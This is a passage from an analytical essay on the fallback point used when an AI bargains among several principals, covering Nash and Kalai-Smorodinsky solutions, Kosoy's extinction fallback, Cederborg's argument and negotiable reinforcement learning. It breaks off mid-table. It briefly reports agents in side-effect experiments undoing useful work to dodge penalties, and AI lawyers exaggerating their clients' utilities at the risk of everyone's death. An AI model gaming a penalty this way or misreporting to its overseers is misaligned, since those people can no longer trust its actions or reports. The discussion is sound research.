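The study's fallback is less clear. In one note, it is 1 for every group, because the product behaves badly when utilities are below 1. In another, gains start from zero. This difference can change which plan wins. For example, one plan might give three groups utilities of 2, 90 and 90, while another gives them 20, 20 and 40. If gains start from zero, the products are 16,200 and 16,000, and the first, more lopsided plan wins. If they start from 1, the products are 7,921 and 14,079, and the second plan wins.

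The main set of scenarios avoids this problem because its only possible outcomes are 1, 51 and 101. With equal groups and these numbers, the product and the sum can strictly disagree only as they do over the medical bills, where the product favors the even plan and the sum favors the lopsided one. Many other rules would also choose the even plan, so choosing it is weak evidence for the Nash product in particular. The study's second set of scenarios, with outcomes anywhere from 1 to 101, provides better evidence, and the same trend appeared there. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximizes the smallest share.

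None of this shows how people think a fallback should affect a compromise, because every group in every scenario had the same fallback. Researchers could test this by repeating the medical-bill question with the $50 fallbacks that switch the Nash solution to the lopsided plan. Many participants might still choose the even plan, since people strongly favor even splits in laboratory experiments.

The study also gave the scenarios to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 favored the Nash product where the rules disagreed. But in the main scenarios where the rules agreed, it chose the plan they agreed on more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the Nash product, not when the prompt just asked for the best compromise.

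### What carries over to a computed bargain

An AI that applies the Nash formula to a straight frontier gives each party its fallback plus half of what remains, and it doesn't favor even splits unless someone builds that in. In the free-bargaining version of the 2017 experiment, the stronger player's fallback averaged 43 percent of the pie and the weaker player's averaged 26 percent. Players who reached agreement split the pie 56 to 44 on average, while the formula would give about 58.5 to 41.5. This gap grows as the fallbacks move further apart, so principals who are used to human negotiations may underestimate how much they stand to lose by accepting an unfavorable fallback.

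A designer could instead train the AI to imitate human bargains, but the even split may not carry over very well. Unlike ten pounds, the goals of a shared AI have no obvious half, because the principals' utilities have no common unit. The states could split the water evenly, but they want it at different times of year, so an even split might be a poor deal for both.

The argument about outside options depends on a process in which people make offers, wait and decide whether to leave. An AI that computes an agreement in one step goes through no such process. A designer who wants the same result has to put it into the calculation, by choosing the outcome that maximizes

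(uA − sA) × (uB − sB), subject to uA ≥ oA and uB ≥ oB.

Here sA and sB are the stalemate payoffs, and oA and oB are the outside options. The two conditions ensure that neither principal would do better by leaving. Replacing sA and sB with the outside options also keeps both principals in the deal, but gives more to the one with the better alternative. The laboratory evidence suggests that the first version, where the outside options serve only as minimums, better describes how people bargain. It can't show that this version is fairer.

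The Oregon votes are a closer comparison when one principal writes the AI's goals and the others can only approve or reject them. An AI developer who wrote the goals could gain by making rejection as bad as possible for everyone else. The Nash formula would remove the advantage of writing the goals, but the developer would still benefit from a fallback that hurt the others more than itself.

Real principals also have to work out what their fallbacks are. The people in Aberdeen could see both fallbacks on a screen before they made an offer. Two states would have to estimate how well each could manage without the other, and an error in those estimates would change a computed bargain as much as a real advantage of the same size.

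## The world as it stood before the AI

Under this fallback, every principal keeps what it held at a chosen date before the shared AI existed. In the river example, the old engineers keep running the dams and each state keeps getting the water it got before. The AI can then choose only outcomes that leave both states at least that well off. The states can look up what each already had, even if they may never agree on how well each could manage alone.

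### The date, the holdings and the passage of time

The date matters whenever holdings have changed recently. If the upstream state finished a second dam last spring, the extra water counts toward the downstream state's fallback if the date is before the dam, and toward the upstream state's if it is after. A future date would be worse, because both states would take what they could before it arrived. Since A gains as much on a straight frontier from lowering B's fallback as from raising its own, A might even pay for a dam that only took water from B. A past date removes this incentive, as long as nobody expected it to be chosen.

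The principals also have to agree on what counts as a holding. Wealth and territory are fairly easy to list, but legal rights and safety are harder. A treaty might entitle the downstream state to 40 percent of the summer flow, which is far less water in a dry year than in a wet one, so the right and the water are different holdings. A state's safety depends on its neighbors' armies as well as its own. Because the fallback is a single utility number for each principal, it protects the principal's total utility, not each holding. The AI could flood one of the downstream state's valleys if it compensated that state enough.

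The world before the AI can be defined as a snapshot, which keeps holdings as they were on a given date, or as a path, which starts from the same holdings and lets them change as they would have without the AI. Even a snapshot needs an assumption about time, because the value of an income depends on whether it lasts for a year or for life.

If the downstream state's wells are running dry, they still hold water in a snapshot of the world before the AI but end up empty on the path the world would have taken without it. A state with a growing economy would prefer the path. The difference can be enormous for individuals, since a dying patient is alive in the snapshot and may be dead within a year on the path. On the straight frontier worth 100 points, changing the fallback from the present to history without AI lowered A's share from 54 points to 52. A path on which nobody ever builds such an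 AI is a separate candidate with its own prediction problems.

### Baselines in research on side effects

AI researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop AI systems from causing damage that nobody had asked for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and reward. If an agent's only reward is for crossing a room quickly, it may smash a vase on the way. Their remedy subtracts a penalty at every step:

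reward − β × (deviation of the actual world from a baseline world)

β sets the weight of the penalty. It should be large enough to save the vase, but small enough to let the agent break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The researchers compared three baselines, each with a rough counterpart in bargaining.

| Baseline | World used for comparison | Perverse incentive | Counterpart in bargaining |
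|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Blocking changes that others make | Snapshot |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own useful work | Path |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Letting harm it set in motion run its course | A fallback that resets after each agreement |

The experiments took place in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under two of the three measures of deviation, because eating it is irreversible. Under the third measure, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no effect. With either of the other baselines, the agent left the dish alone,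 since the customer would have eaten it anyway.

In another grid, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the world where the agent never acted. Versions that penalized only irreversible changes didn't put it back. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent neither took the sushi nor put the vase back.

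However, it has its own weakness. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) describes a car that accelerates towards a crossing where a pedestrian is walking. The car receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty and braking may even bring one. Krakovna suggests going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every moment the vase stays whole, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

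These tests used toy worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by evaluating the agents, for example with emulated tools, rather than by training them to avoid the damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses baselines to measure impact and constrain behavior, not to judge how well an agent performs. A fallback in bargaining differs from these baselines because, besides constraining the AI, it is the point from which each principal measures its gains.

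The perverse incentives are therefore different. A snapshot wouldn't make a shared AI take the sushi from a customer who was one of its principals, because the customer gains by eating it. But ordinary change also leaves some principals worse off. If the neighbors put up solar panels, the upstream state's electricity sells for less, while its fallback stays at the old income. The AI must then make up the loss from the joint gains or stop the panels. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, set aside the starting-state baseline because they think this much stagnation is undesirable.

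With a path, the AI has no reason to undo a rescue, but the rescued party gets a smaller share of the agreement. Suppose each state's fallback is 20 and they divide 100 points evenly. If the path includes a flood that only the AI can prevent, and the flood would cut the downstream state's fallback to 0, the split becomes 60–40 in favor of the upstream state. The downstream state gets 10 points less than it would under a snapshot.

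A fallback that resets after each agreement brings back the problem of the moving car. If the AI starts filling a reservoir this year, the fallback next year is a half-dry valley, and the downstream state has to bargain for water it used to have. Resetting also makes mistakes harder to reverse, because the AI can't take back an accidental windfall without compensating whoever received it.

### The case for existing holdings

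The main practical advantage of a snapshot is that people can check it. Land registers, bank records and river gauges show what the states had, but there are no records of how a hypothetical rival AI would have performed. Someone still has to convert the holdings into utilities, but the states can start from shared facts. The threats that Diffractor describes also cannot change a snapshot of a past date. The upstream state can plan to flood its neighbor if talks fail, but the plan does not change how much water each state had last year.

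Starting from the present also feels natural. The health scenarios in *Intuitions of Compromise* describe each proposal as an improvement on current conditions, such as a shorter wait for an appointment or a longer life, and no group has to accept a loss. In real politics, people often fight a reform because they might lose from it, and those with the most to lose tend to have the most power to stop it. Promising that they will keep at least what they have makes it easier for them to join.

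Using the present as the fallback doesn't guarantee that the parties will sign. In the two-resource example, A gets 80 with this fallback and could get 70 from a solo AI, so it has reason to sign. On the straight frontier, A gets only 54 and would do better to leave. A fallback based on existing holdings may therefore satisfy a landowner but fail to keep a state or company that could build a powerful AI by itself.

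### The case against existing holdings

A snapshot includes whatever people gained by force or fraud before the date. Suppose the upstream state seized a valley thirty years ago, which raised its fallback from 10 to 30 and lowered its neighbor's from 30 to 10. With 100 points to divide, the agreement moves from 40–60 to 60–40, so the upstream state keeps the full 20 points it took. Half of that gain comes from its own higher fallback and half from its neighbor's lower one. If the AI raised the total to 1,000, the seizure would still be worth 20 points, but these would be a much smaller share of the agreement.

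An earlier date would put the valley back in the downstream state's fallback, but thirty years later families from upstream may have built houses there. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI that reverses its own old changes may do severe harm, because other people have since made decisions that relied on them, and the same is true of land. The principals would have to decide after how many years correcting a wrong does more harm than good.

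Holdings also go out of date once AI changes the economy. A translator's salary might be a generous fallback today, but if machines translate for almost nothing, the AI would have to keep paying for work nobody needs. If other goods became a hundred times cheaper, a guarantee of last year's living standard would be cheap to honor but would protect little. A guarantee of last year's army might leave a state defenseless against new weapons. The principals could update the list of holdings as the economy changed, but then they would have to argue about the fallback again.

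Finally, the rule that nobody may lose gives every principal a veto. That is manageable for two states, but much harder for a large population. If each of 10,000 people had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being at least as well off as before, the chance that nobody would be worse off would be about 1 in 22,000. Real gains aren't independent, and an AI could design its plan to protect people who would otherwise lose, but some people might still object to every plan.

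### Cederborg's claim that no improvement exists

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) examines AIs that take their goals from billions of people. One of them picks whatever option would beat every other option in a majority vote. If 51 percent of people agree about everything and would mildly like to see the other 49 percent hurt, this AI hurts the minority as much as possible. A rule that nobody may end up worse off than before looks like an obvious protection. A random-dictator proposal that Cederborg discusses contains such a rule, and its baseline is a world without superintelligent AI.

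Cederborg replies that no powerful AI could satisfy the rule. His example is Bob, who believes that anyone as powerful as this AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much he personally received. Dave, a heretic who doesn't want to be punished, is worse off than before if the AI punishes him, and Bob is worse off by his own standards if it doesn't.

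Doing nothing doesn't solve the problem, because Bob thinks an AI that could punish Dave but doesn't act has also neglected its duty. One commenter on the post suggested using as the fallback what would happen if the AI were built but did nothing. Inaction would then make no one worse off than the fallback. Cederborg answers with a second Bob, who thinks a machine that never acts isn't a moral agent, but who objects if it does anything while leaving Dave unpunished. With this second Bob and Dave in the population, any action the AI takes makes someone worse off, so there is still no Pareto improvement.

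The logic is sound because an outcome is permitted only if everyone accepts it. If one person rejects every outcome with punishment and another rejects every outcome without it, no permitted outcome remains. A cleverer AI with more options would still find none. Such people probably exist. If one person in a billion held Bob's view and would accept nothing in exchange for giving it up, the world would contain about eight of them.

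The commenter put the chance that people like Bob would rule out every improvement at only about 20 percent, partly because they might change their minds if they knew more and thought for longer. But all of them would have to change their minds. The commenter also suggested that the AI could create a second AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to. Cederborg thinks Bob would see this as another way of leaving Dave unpunished.

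The claim is much weaker when the principals are two states. Governments routinely sign treaties that some of their citizens consider immoral, and a government can accept an AI that leaves heretics alone. However, the guarantee then protects the states and not the people in them.

### Compensation, expected gains and other people's lives

Compensation works if the person who objects would accept something in return. In an example from the discussion of Cederborg's post, nine heretics and one fanatic can make twenty cakes. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic values a cake of his own at 1, loses 1 for each cake a heretic gets, and gains 1 for each unit of torture a heretic suffers. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he is ahead by 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic is ahead by 1.

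This is also the Nash solution if they can divide the cakes freely. Without his hatred, the fanatic would have received two cakes, so it has earned him nine. The solution includes no torture, because giving the fanatic one of a heretic's cakes raises the fanatic's utility by 2, while a unit of torture harms the heretic just as much and raises the fanatic's utility by only 1. But Cederborg expects people who are only just willing to accept a bribe to dominate such agreements, and to demand control over how others live rather than goods. Compensation also doesn't solve the problem of Bob, who would not accept any bribe.

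Another reply is to judge each principal's expected gain when the agreement begins. Some change of this kind is unavoidable, since any large project will hurt someone by accident. If AI-run dams gave a village a 99 percent chance of gaining 5 points and a 1 percent chance of losing 100, the village would gain 3.95 points on average and could reasonably accept.

Judging outcomes by expected gains can produce a worse result when people want opposite things. A milder Bob might gain 10 points if the AI punishes Dave and lose 2 if it doesn't, while Dave loses 40 if it punishes him and gains 10 if it doesn't. A lottery leaves both no worse off on average if the chance of punishment is between one in six and one in five. An improvement found this way therefore includes a substantial chance that the AI does something terrible to Dave.

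The third reply is to ignore objections to what other people do with their own lives, so Dave's heresy would be his own business. Cederborg answers that Bob's complaint is about the AI's character, not Dave's happiness, so a rule that removed only the wish to see others suffer would not remove it. He adds a case without hostility, in which two followers of ancient Egyptian religion want to rebuild different temples from the same stones. Each thinks an AI with the power to restore the right temple has a duty to do so.

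A broader rule could handle both cases by counting only what happens to each principal's own holdings. Bob keeps his house, savings and safety, so he has no veto over Dave. If the stones had an owner on the chosen date, the owner decides what happens to them. At least some improvements would probably pass this test, but it would no longer measure whether everyone is better off by their own standards. Someone's objection to slavery in another country would not count either. The list of holdings also becomes even more important, because anything missing from it gets no protection.

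### Who gains

Owners of land, capital and legal privileges gain most from this fallback when the agreement divides a nearly fixed total. They gain less when the AI creates far more than anyone owns today, and in the two-resource example the Nash agreement is the same whether the fallback is this one or extinction. A principal that is already content can gain even if it owns little, as B did when it rated the present at 50.

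Using a snapshot of the world on a given date as the fallback, rather than the path the world would have taken without the AI, helps people whose situation is getting worse and hurts people whose prospects are improving. People who lost land or rights before that date have to give something up in the bargain to get them back. People born after it have no holdings in the snapshot unless the principals decide to give them some.

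## A world with no AI

Principals who can't agree on the goals of a shared AI may end up without one. If nobody builds a powerful AI, people go on solving their problems with ordinary technology. If someone outside the talks builds one and can't control it, it may kill everyone. A designer who picks "a world with no AI" as the fallback could mean either outcome, because in both cases the principals have no AI that works for them.

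Whether the fallback is extinction or a world with no AI may not matter much if the principals feel the same way about extinction. In the two-resource example, extinction was worth (0, 0) and a world with no AI was worth (12, 8), and the Nash agreement was (80, 60) with either fallback. Any lottery between the two also leads to (80, 60), so the principals wouldn't need to agree on how likely extinction is. The choice of fallback matters far more when some principals mind extinction much less than others.

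### History without AI

This version of the fallback covers a very long stretch of history rather than a single moment. To predict it, someone first has to explain why nobody ever builds a powerful AI. A permanent worldwide ban would need inspectors in every country and probably a strong international authority, so some governments would lose power they have now. A technical obstacle would let governments keep that power, but no such obstacle exists if the principals are about to build the AI themselves. The designer also has to decide which existing software counts as AI. If today's language models and chip factories remain, somebody will probably use them to build something stronger, but removing them would deprive some principals of tools they already depend on.

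How far ahead the designer looks also matters. Suppose the upstream state has an income of 100 that grows by 1 percent a year, while the downstream state has an income of 40 that grows by 4 percent.

| Years from now | Upstream income | Downstream income |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 59 |
| 31 | 136 | 135 |
| 60 | 182 | 421 |

The upstream state would want to stop the forecast after ten years, and the downstream state would want to run it for sixty. Small forecasting errors also compound over time. If the downstream economy grew by 3 percent instead of 4, its income after sixty years would be 236 instead of 421. Wars, epidemics and inventions are harder to predict than growth, and each would alter the rest of the forecast.

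Neither state could prove the other's forecast of a world without AI wrong, because that world will never exist. Each therefore has reason to predict that it would prosper there and that the other would do badly. The AI could make the forecast instead, but the states would then have to trust its predictions about a whole century without being able to check them.

A long history without AI favors states with young populations, churches that are gaining members, and people who are content with an ordinary human life. Old and sick people do badly. If an 80-year-old's remaining years without AI are worth 2 points and a 20-year-old's are worth 12, the 80-year-old would get 45 of 100 points and the 20-year-old would get 55, even if the AI could keep both of them alive for centuries.

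### Kosoy's extinction fallback

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed the other version in an online discussion in 2021. In her proposal, an AI finds a bargain between all its users, and the disagreement point is that everyone dies. She argued that this is a natural choice if the alternative to an aligned AI is an unaligned one that wipes out humanity. The AI could represent the fallback by considering what would happen if it pursued an unaligned goal itself. Kosoy called this approach weird and risky, but thought it would work as a first approximation.

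An extinction fallback requires no forecast of the next hundred years. It also doesn't depend on existing wealth and power, since a landowner and a tenant would both be dead. It leaves little room for threats, because the upstream state can't improve its position by planning to flood its neighbor's fields if nobody would be alive to farm them anyway. Diffractor has looked for "kinder fallback points" that depend less on threats, and extinction has that advantage.

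The proposal guarantees every user an outcome at least as good as death, a minimum that a lonely life in a comfortable prison might meet. Kosoy hoped that everyone would have at least a private world of their own, and that the result would be good enough that nobody would start a war or an AI race to get something better. The minimum alone guarantees neither, so most of the protection has to come from the bargaining solution.

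The users are the people alive when the AI starts. Kosoy included only them because the AI can only reliably identify people who exist, and its builders only need those people's consent. Future people would matter to the extent that the users care about them. Another participant imagined that 90 percent of users want to admit future people to later rounds of bargaining, while 10 percent refuse to give up any of their own power. Over many rounds, the 10 percent might end up with nearly all the power. Kosoy replied that the AI would bargain only once. The 10 percent would keep roughly a tenth of the power forever, which she thought was acceptable in exchange for their consent.

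### Protecting people whom others hate

Kosoy worried about famous or infamous people whom millions would like to hurt. She thought the Nash solution would give such people an outcome better than death but perhaps worse than a private world of their own. She expected the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to protect them better because it comes close to maximizing the smallest share that anyone gets.

An example shows why. Suppose one man's life could be worth anything from 0, which is no better than death, to 10, which is ideal. The AI can also give everyone else an ideal life worth 10, but each of them dislikes him and loses 0.1 points for every point his life is worth. Even if he flourishes, they still have 9 points each. If his life is worth t and n people dislike him, the Nash solution maximizes

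t × (10 − 0.1t)ⁿ.

The answer is t = 100 / (n + 1), capped at 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets t / 10 equal to (10 − 0.1t) / 10, so t is about 9.1 for any number of people.

| People who dislike him | His utility, Nash | His utility, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001 | 9.1 |

The Nash product includes one factor for each person, so small percentage gains for a million people outweigh an enormous percentage loss for one. Kalai-Smorodinsky compares only the fractions people receive, and a million people with the same mild dislike all receive the same fraction.

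Kosoy noted that very unequal maximum payoffs could weaken this protection. For example, a fanatic might value the man's misery so highly that an ideal private life, with the man flourishing, is worth only 0.1 to the fanatic out of a possible 10. Equal fractions then leave both of them with about 5. Taken literally, the rule would also hold everyone else to about half of what they could have, which would benefit nobody. The AI would need a further instruction to keep raising the others' payoffs wherever it could without lowering anyone's.

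### A bargain in two stages

Even under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the man loses something because other people dislike him. Kosoy opposed giving majorities this kind of power over private life. Her example was a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and would prefer that it not happen anywhere. She would rather accept that things she disapproves of happen far away than let other people control her own life.

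Her improved version therefore starts by setting aside people's wishes about each other's experiences. Let xᵢ stand for everything that user i experiences, x₋ᵢ for everything the other users experience, and y for anything else people care about that nobody can observe directly. If user i's true utility is uᵢ, the altered utility is

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y).

The formula replaces the others' real experiences, x₋ᵢ, with x′, the experiences user i would most like them to have. It leaves user i's own experience and y unchanged. Kosoy named Dᵢ the "denosing" operator, after "nosy preferences", which are preferences about how other people live.

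1. It bargains over the altered utilities, with everyone dying as the fallback.
2. It calculates what the resulting outcome would be worth to each user under their true utilities. These numbers become the new fallback.
3. It bargains again from that fallback, this time over the true utilities.

In the example of the hated man, each of the million people enters the first bargain imagining that he is already as miserable as they would like. What really happens to him doesn't affect their altered utilities, so they have no reason to bargain against him, and the AI gives everyone an ideal life. Under the true utilities, that outcome is worth 10 points to him and 9 to each of the others. In the second bargain, the others could gain only by making him worse off than this new fallback, which the rules forbid, so he keeps his 10 points however many people dislike him.

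The second bargain allows people to trade. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an ideal life worth 10, but each life includes something that is worth 1 to its owner and lowers the other person's utility by 5. The first bargain ignores those losses and leaves both with a true utility of 5. In the second, they agree to give up both things and end up with 9 each.

Altering the utilities removes kind wishes as well as cruel ones. For example, a mother enters the first bargain imagining that her son is already happy, so she gives up nothing to help him. He has to bargain for himself, although she can still trade on his behalf in the second stage. This is probably a small loss if the son is also a user.

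The two-stage version also weakens the original floor. Someone might end up sharing a world with a flourishing enemy even though they would rather die. The first bargain guarantees only that they do at least as well as death when they imagine their enemy living as they would wish. This weaker guarantee seems fair because it protects the enemy, but it no longer covers everything a person cares about.

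The first stage also doesn't remove objections about y, including the fanatic's complaint about the character of an AI that spares heretics. For extreme cases, Kosoy suggested a stronger operator that lets a user imagine that y is ideal too.

A participant in the discussion found a harder problem. Suppose Carl wants to experience his enemy's suffering in every detail. Such an experience might contain a working copy of the enemy that really suffers. If the AI counts the copy as part of Carl's experience, the first bargain grants Carl's wish, and the enemy then has to bargain from a fallback that includes the suffering. If the AI counts the copy as a separate user, Carl imagines a suffering enemy but receives one who is living out his own wildest fantasies.

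Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a more rigorous theory could rule other users' minds out of scope, so that almost any experience would satisfy a wish like Carl's. She acknowledged that the theory she had in mind brought bigger problems. The other participant doubted that excluding other minds would be enough, because Carl could describe his wish indirectly, for example by asking to see suffering in circumstances where he had strong evidence that the victim was really his enemy.

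### Principals who mind extinction least

With extinction as the fallback, the principals who fear it least have the most leverage. Suppose A's and B's utilities always add up to 1. B rates extinction at 0, while A rates it at 0.6. The straight-line formula gives A

(1 + 0.6 − 0) / 2 = 0.8,

which leaves B with 0.2. If A had also rated extinction at 0, each would have received 0.5. A's rating means that it would rather see everyone die than let B have everything, and B has to pay for that.

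Such a principal need not be cruel. A might be a negative utilitarian, who thinks the most important goal is to reduce suffering, or might expect a better life after death. If the fallback is instead that history continues, the same attitude could help A much less in the bargaining. For example, if A rates a future of ordinary human suffering at only 0.1 and B rates it at 0, A gets 0.55.

The shape of the frontier can also limit this leverage. In the two-resource example, if A rates extinction at 60 out of 100, the Nash agreement stays at (80, 60). If B rated extinction at 60 instead and A rated it at 0, the agreement would move to (40, 80), and A would get half as much.

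A person who thinks extinction is better than any world with people in it is a more serious problem. Some antinatalists, who believe it is wrong to bring people into existence, might hold this view. If the fallback is extinction, no outcome with people in it would leave such a person at least as well off, so an AI that applied the rule literally would have to choose extinction, even if only one person among eight billion held this view. If the fallback is the world before the AI, a failed bargain at least leaves people alive.

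The two-stage version should prevent this in many cases. In the first bargain, the antinatalist imagines that everyone else's experience is already ideal by antinatalist standards, so the only life left to bargain over is their own. The outcome of that bargain then replaces extinction as the fallback in the second, so they can no longer insist on extinction there. But if they object to something in y, such as the suffering of wild animals, they could still block the first bargain.

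### Deciding whom to leave out

Kosoy's original proposal allowed for removing some outliers before the bargain. She thought that if everyone were a user, a few people might have preferences so extreme that nothing would be left to agree on. Another participant thought such people almost certainly exist, but couldn't see a principled way to choose whom to remove.

A rule that removes whoever makes agreement impossible may not determine whom to remove. In the dispute over punishing heretics, removing either the fanatic or the heretic would allow the others to agree. Most people would remove the fanatic because they think he is wrong, but the bargain was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

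Screening out people who seem irrational wouldn't work well either. The same participant argued that very intelligent and creative people probably hold a wider range of unusual moral views than others, because they can reason their way to positions they wouldn't pick up from the surrounding culture. Asking people to reflect first might not help, because some would still prefer an empty world after careful thought.

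A numerical limit would be clearer but easy to exploit. If the designer excluded anyone who rated extinction above 0.5, a person who reported 0.49 would still get about 0.75 when bargaining with someone who reported 0. The designer could instead keep everyone in the bargain and set every rating of extinction to 0. A would then get 0.5, which A considers worse than extinction, so the guarantee would fail for people who are inconvenient to satisfy.

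Kosoy came to prefer the stronger operator, which keeps these people in the bargain but ignores their wishes about the rest of the world. She was willing to apply it to negative utilitarians who would truly stick to their principles, and thought there were few of them. The other participant worried that it would also ignore the wishes of altruists who accept some risk of extinction because they fear a future full of suffering. The designer would have to choose whom to apply the operator to, because if it applied to everyone, nobody's wishes about the rest of the world would count and the AI would have no basis for deciding what happens there.

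Whoever builds the AI would probably have to decide whom to exclude before the bargain begins, and the people excluded would have no say. Excluding a few dozen people who want humanity to end would draw little protest, but excluding a religion whose members look forward to the end of the world would be harder to defend.

### Claiming that survival is worse than death

The examples so far assume that the AI knows everyone's utilities. Kosoy pointed out that people have reason to misrepresent their utilities once an AI serves more than one user. If the fallback is extinction, people gain the most by pretending not to mind extinction much.

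Kosoy suggested giving each user an AI lawyer, which would make the best possible case for that user. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. She admitted that the result would no longer be the exact bargaining solution.

Another participant replied that each lawyer would have the same incentive to lie as its client. A lawyer could claim that outcomes its client would gladly accept are worse than death, to exclude them and force a better offer. If both lawyers did this, they might exclude every agreement. Each would weigh the gain from a bigger lie against the added risk, so the chance of everyone dying would not be zero. The participant compared this to an AI race, in which each side ignores part of the harm that its risks cause others.

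Suppose again that A's and B's utilities always add up to 1. A really rates extinction at 0, and A's lawyer thinks B's lawyer is equally likely to report any rating from 0 to 1. If the two ratings add up to more than 1, no agreement is possible and everyone dies. If A's lawyer reports r, A's average payoff is

(1 − r)(1 + 3r) / 4.

An honest report of 0 always leads to an agreement and is worth 0.25 on average. The best report is one third, which raises the average to 0.33 but brings a one in three chance of extinction. This result depends on the lawyer not knowing exactly what the other lawyer will report. If both knew, they could still exaggerate, but they would stop before their ratings added up to more than 1.

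*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same point about conflict between advanced AIs. Conflict may leave everyone involved worse off, but agents who are uncertain about each other may still think it worth the risk if their preferences or expectations are extreme enough.

An extinction fallback discourages exaggeration only if the principals believe that failure would lead to extinction. No sensible designer would let an AI kill everyone because two reports were incompatible, and if the lawyers know that the real consequence is milder, they have less reason not to exaggerate. If a failed bargain would actually leave A with 0.2, the best report in the example rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and so does the chance of failure.

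Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed several alternatives. A less powerful AI could help scan people's minds into a computer, where the shared AI could inspect their preferences directly. It could also help build perfect lie detectors, though these might not catch people who had deceived themselves. Another possibility was to design rules that reward honesty, but most known rules of this kind rely on payments, which do not seem to apply here. Many theorems show that, without money, such rules cannot do what one would like them to do.

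Her two remaining suggestions need less new technology. The AI could learn people's preferences from what they did before they had any reason to mislead it, and it could start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. For example, someone who has worn a seat belt for forty years and paid for expensive medical treatment would struggle to convince the AI that they don't mind dying. Kosoy wasn't sure that past behavior would provide enough information. It shows how much people want to go on living, but few people have ever had to make a choice that reveals how much they would mind everyone else dying.

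## Each principal's best AI of its own

If talks over a shared AI failed, each principal able to build a powerful AI would end up with its own, rather than with extinction or a world without AI. Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* starts from a case like this, in which two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If the joint AI would serve one nation too badly, that nation builds its own. The joint system then never exists, so the question of whose values it ought to serve is moot. Critch fears that the nations would then race each other, with less time to check that their systems are safe. He also thinks that slow or complicated talks make this outcome more likely, even when a good deal is available.

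A shared AI therefore has to meet a participation constraint, which means that each principal must expect at least as much from it as from going alone. If π is the AI's policy, its rule for acting on what it observes, the constraint is

EA[uA; π] ≥ dA and EB[uB; π] ≥ dB.

Here EA is the average that A expects by its own beliefs, and dA is what A expects from its solo AI.

Putting the AI on the Pareto frontier doesn't guarantee that each principal does at least as well as it would with its own AI, since an AI that serves A and ignores B is also on the frontier. Choosing how much weight the AI gives each principal may not be enough either. In the river example, suppose the AI maximizes 0.7 times the upstream state's utility plus 0.3 times the downstream state's. Power and Mixed both score 0.7, and so does any lottery between them. If the upstream state values a solo AI at 0.85, it will refuse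 some of these lotteries, but maximizing the weighted sum doesn't rule them out. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves and each pair of weights picks out a single point.

### When the principals expect different things

Because the constraint uses each principal's own beliefs, a deal can be possible where an even split would fail. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If each could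 get 22 from a separate robot, they would reject an even split but accept this bet.

Desai and colleagues prove that under any policy on the frontier, the AI has to settle bets by multiplying each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to what the AI then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. The AI would split the cake only if neither had more than two thirds of the total weight, so Alice gets all of it. Over time, the AI gives more and more priority to whoever predicts its observations better.

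Both owners expect to gain from the bet when they sign, but one of them will regret it. If the cake looks green, Alice gets nothing and would rather have her own robot. The proof assumes that the owners choose a policy once and stay with it, which is a demanding assumption if the owners are two states. Suppose the loser can still leave after seeing the cake and get 12 elsewhere. The robot can keep the loser from leaving by splitting the cake with 60 percent probability and otherwise giving it all to the winner. The loser then expects 12 and the winner 24, so at the start each owner expects 22.8. That is still more than 22, but the right to leave removes most of the bet's value to each owner.

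### Why a solo AI has no single value

A principal can sometimes tell fairly easily what it could get alone. Two households with separate home robots hardly affect each other, so each can judge its own robot without knowing much about the neighbor's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that little is lost in such cases if each party runs its own AI. But the two states on the river can't judge their solo AIs separately, because the downstream state's AI can use only the water that the upstream state's AI releases.

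For very powerful AIs, a solo value depends on who finishes first, how much damage a conflict does, and whether anyone stays in control of the result. A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose a shared AI would be safe and would create 100 points to divide. If the principals race instead, A wins everything with probability pA, but there is a probability r that the winner loses control of its AI and everyone gets nothing. Conflict also costs A an amount cA. Then

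dA = 100 × pA × (1 − r) − cA,

and B's solo value has the same form. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, the straight-line formula gives these deals:

| Assumptions about the race | Solo values (A, B) | Deal (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
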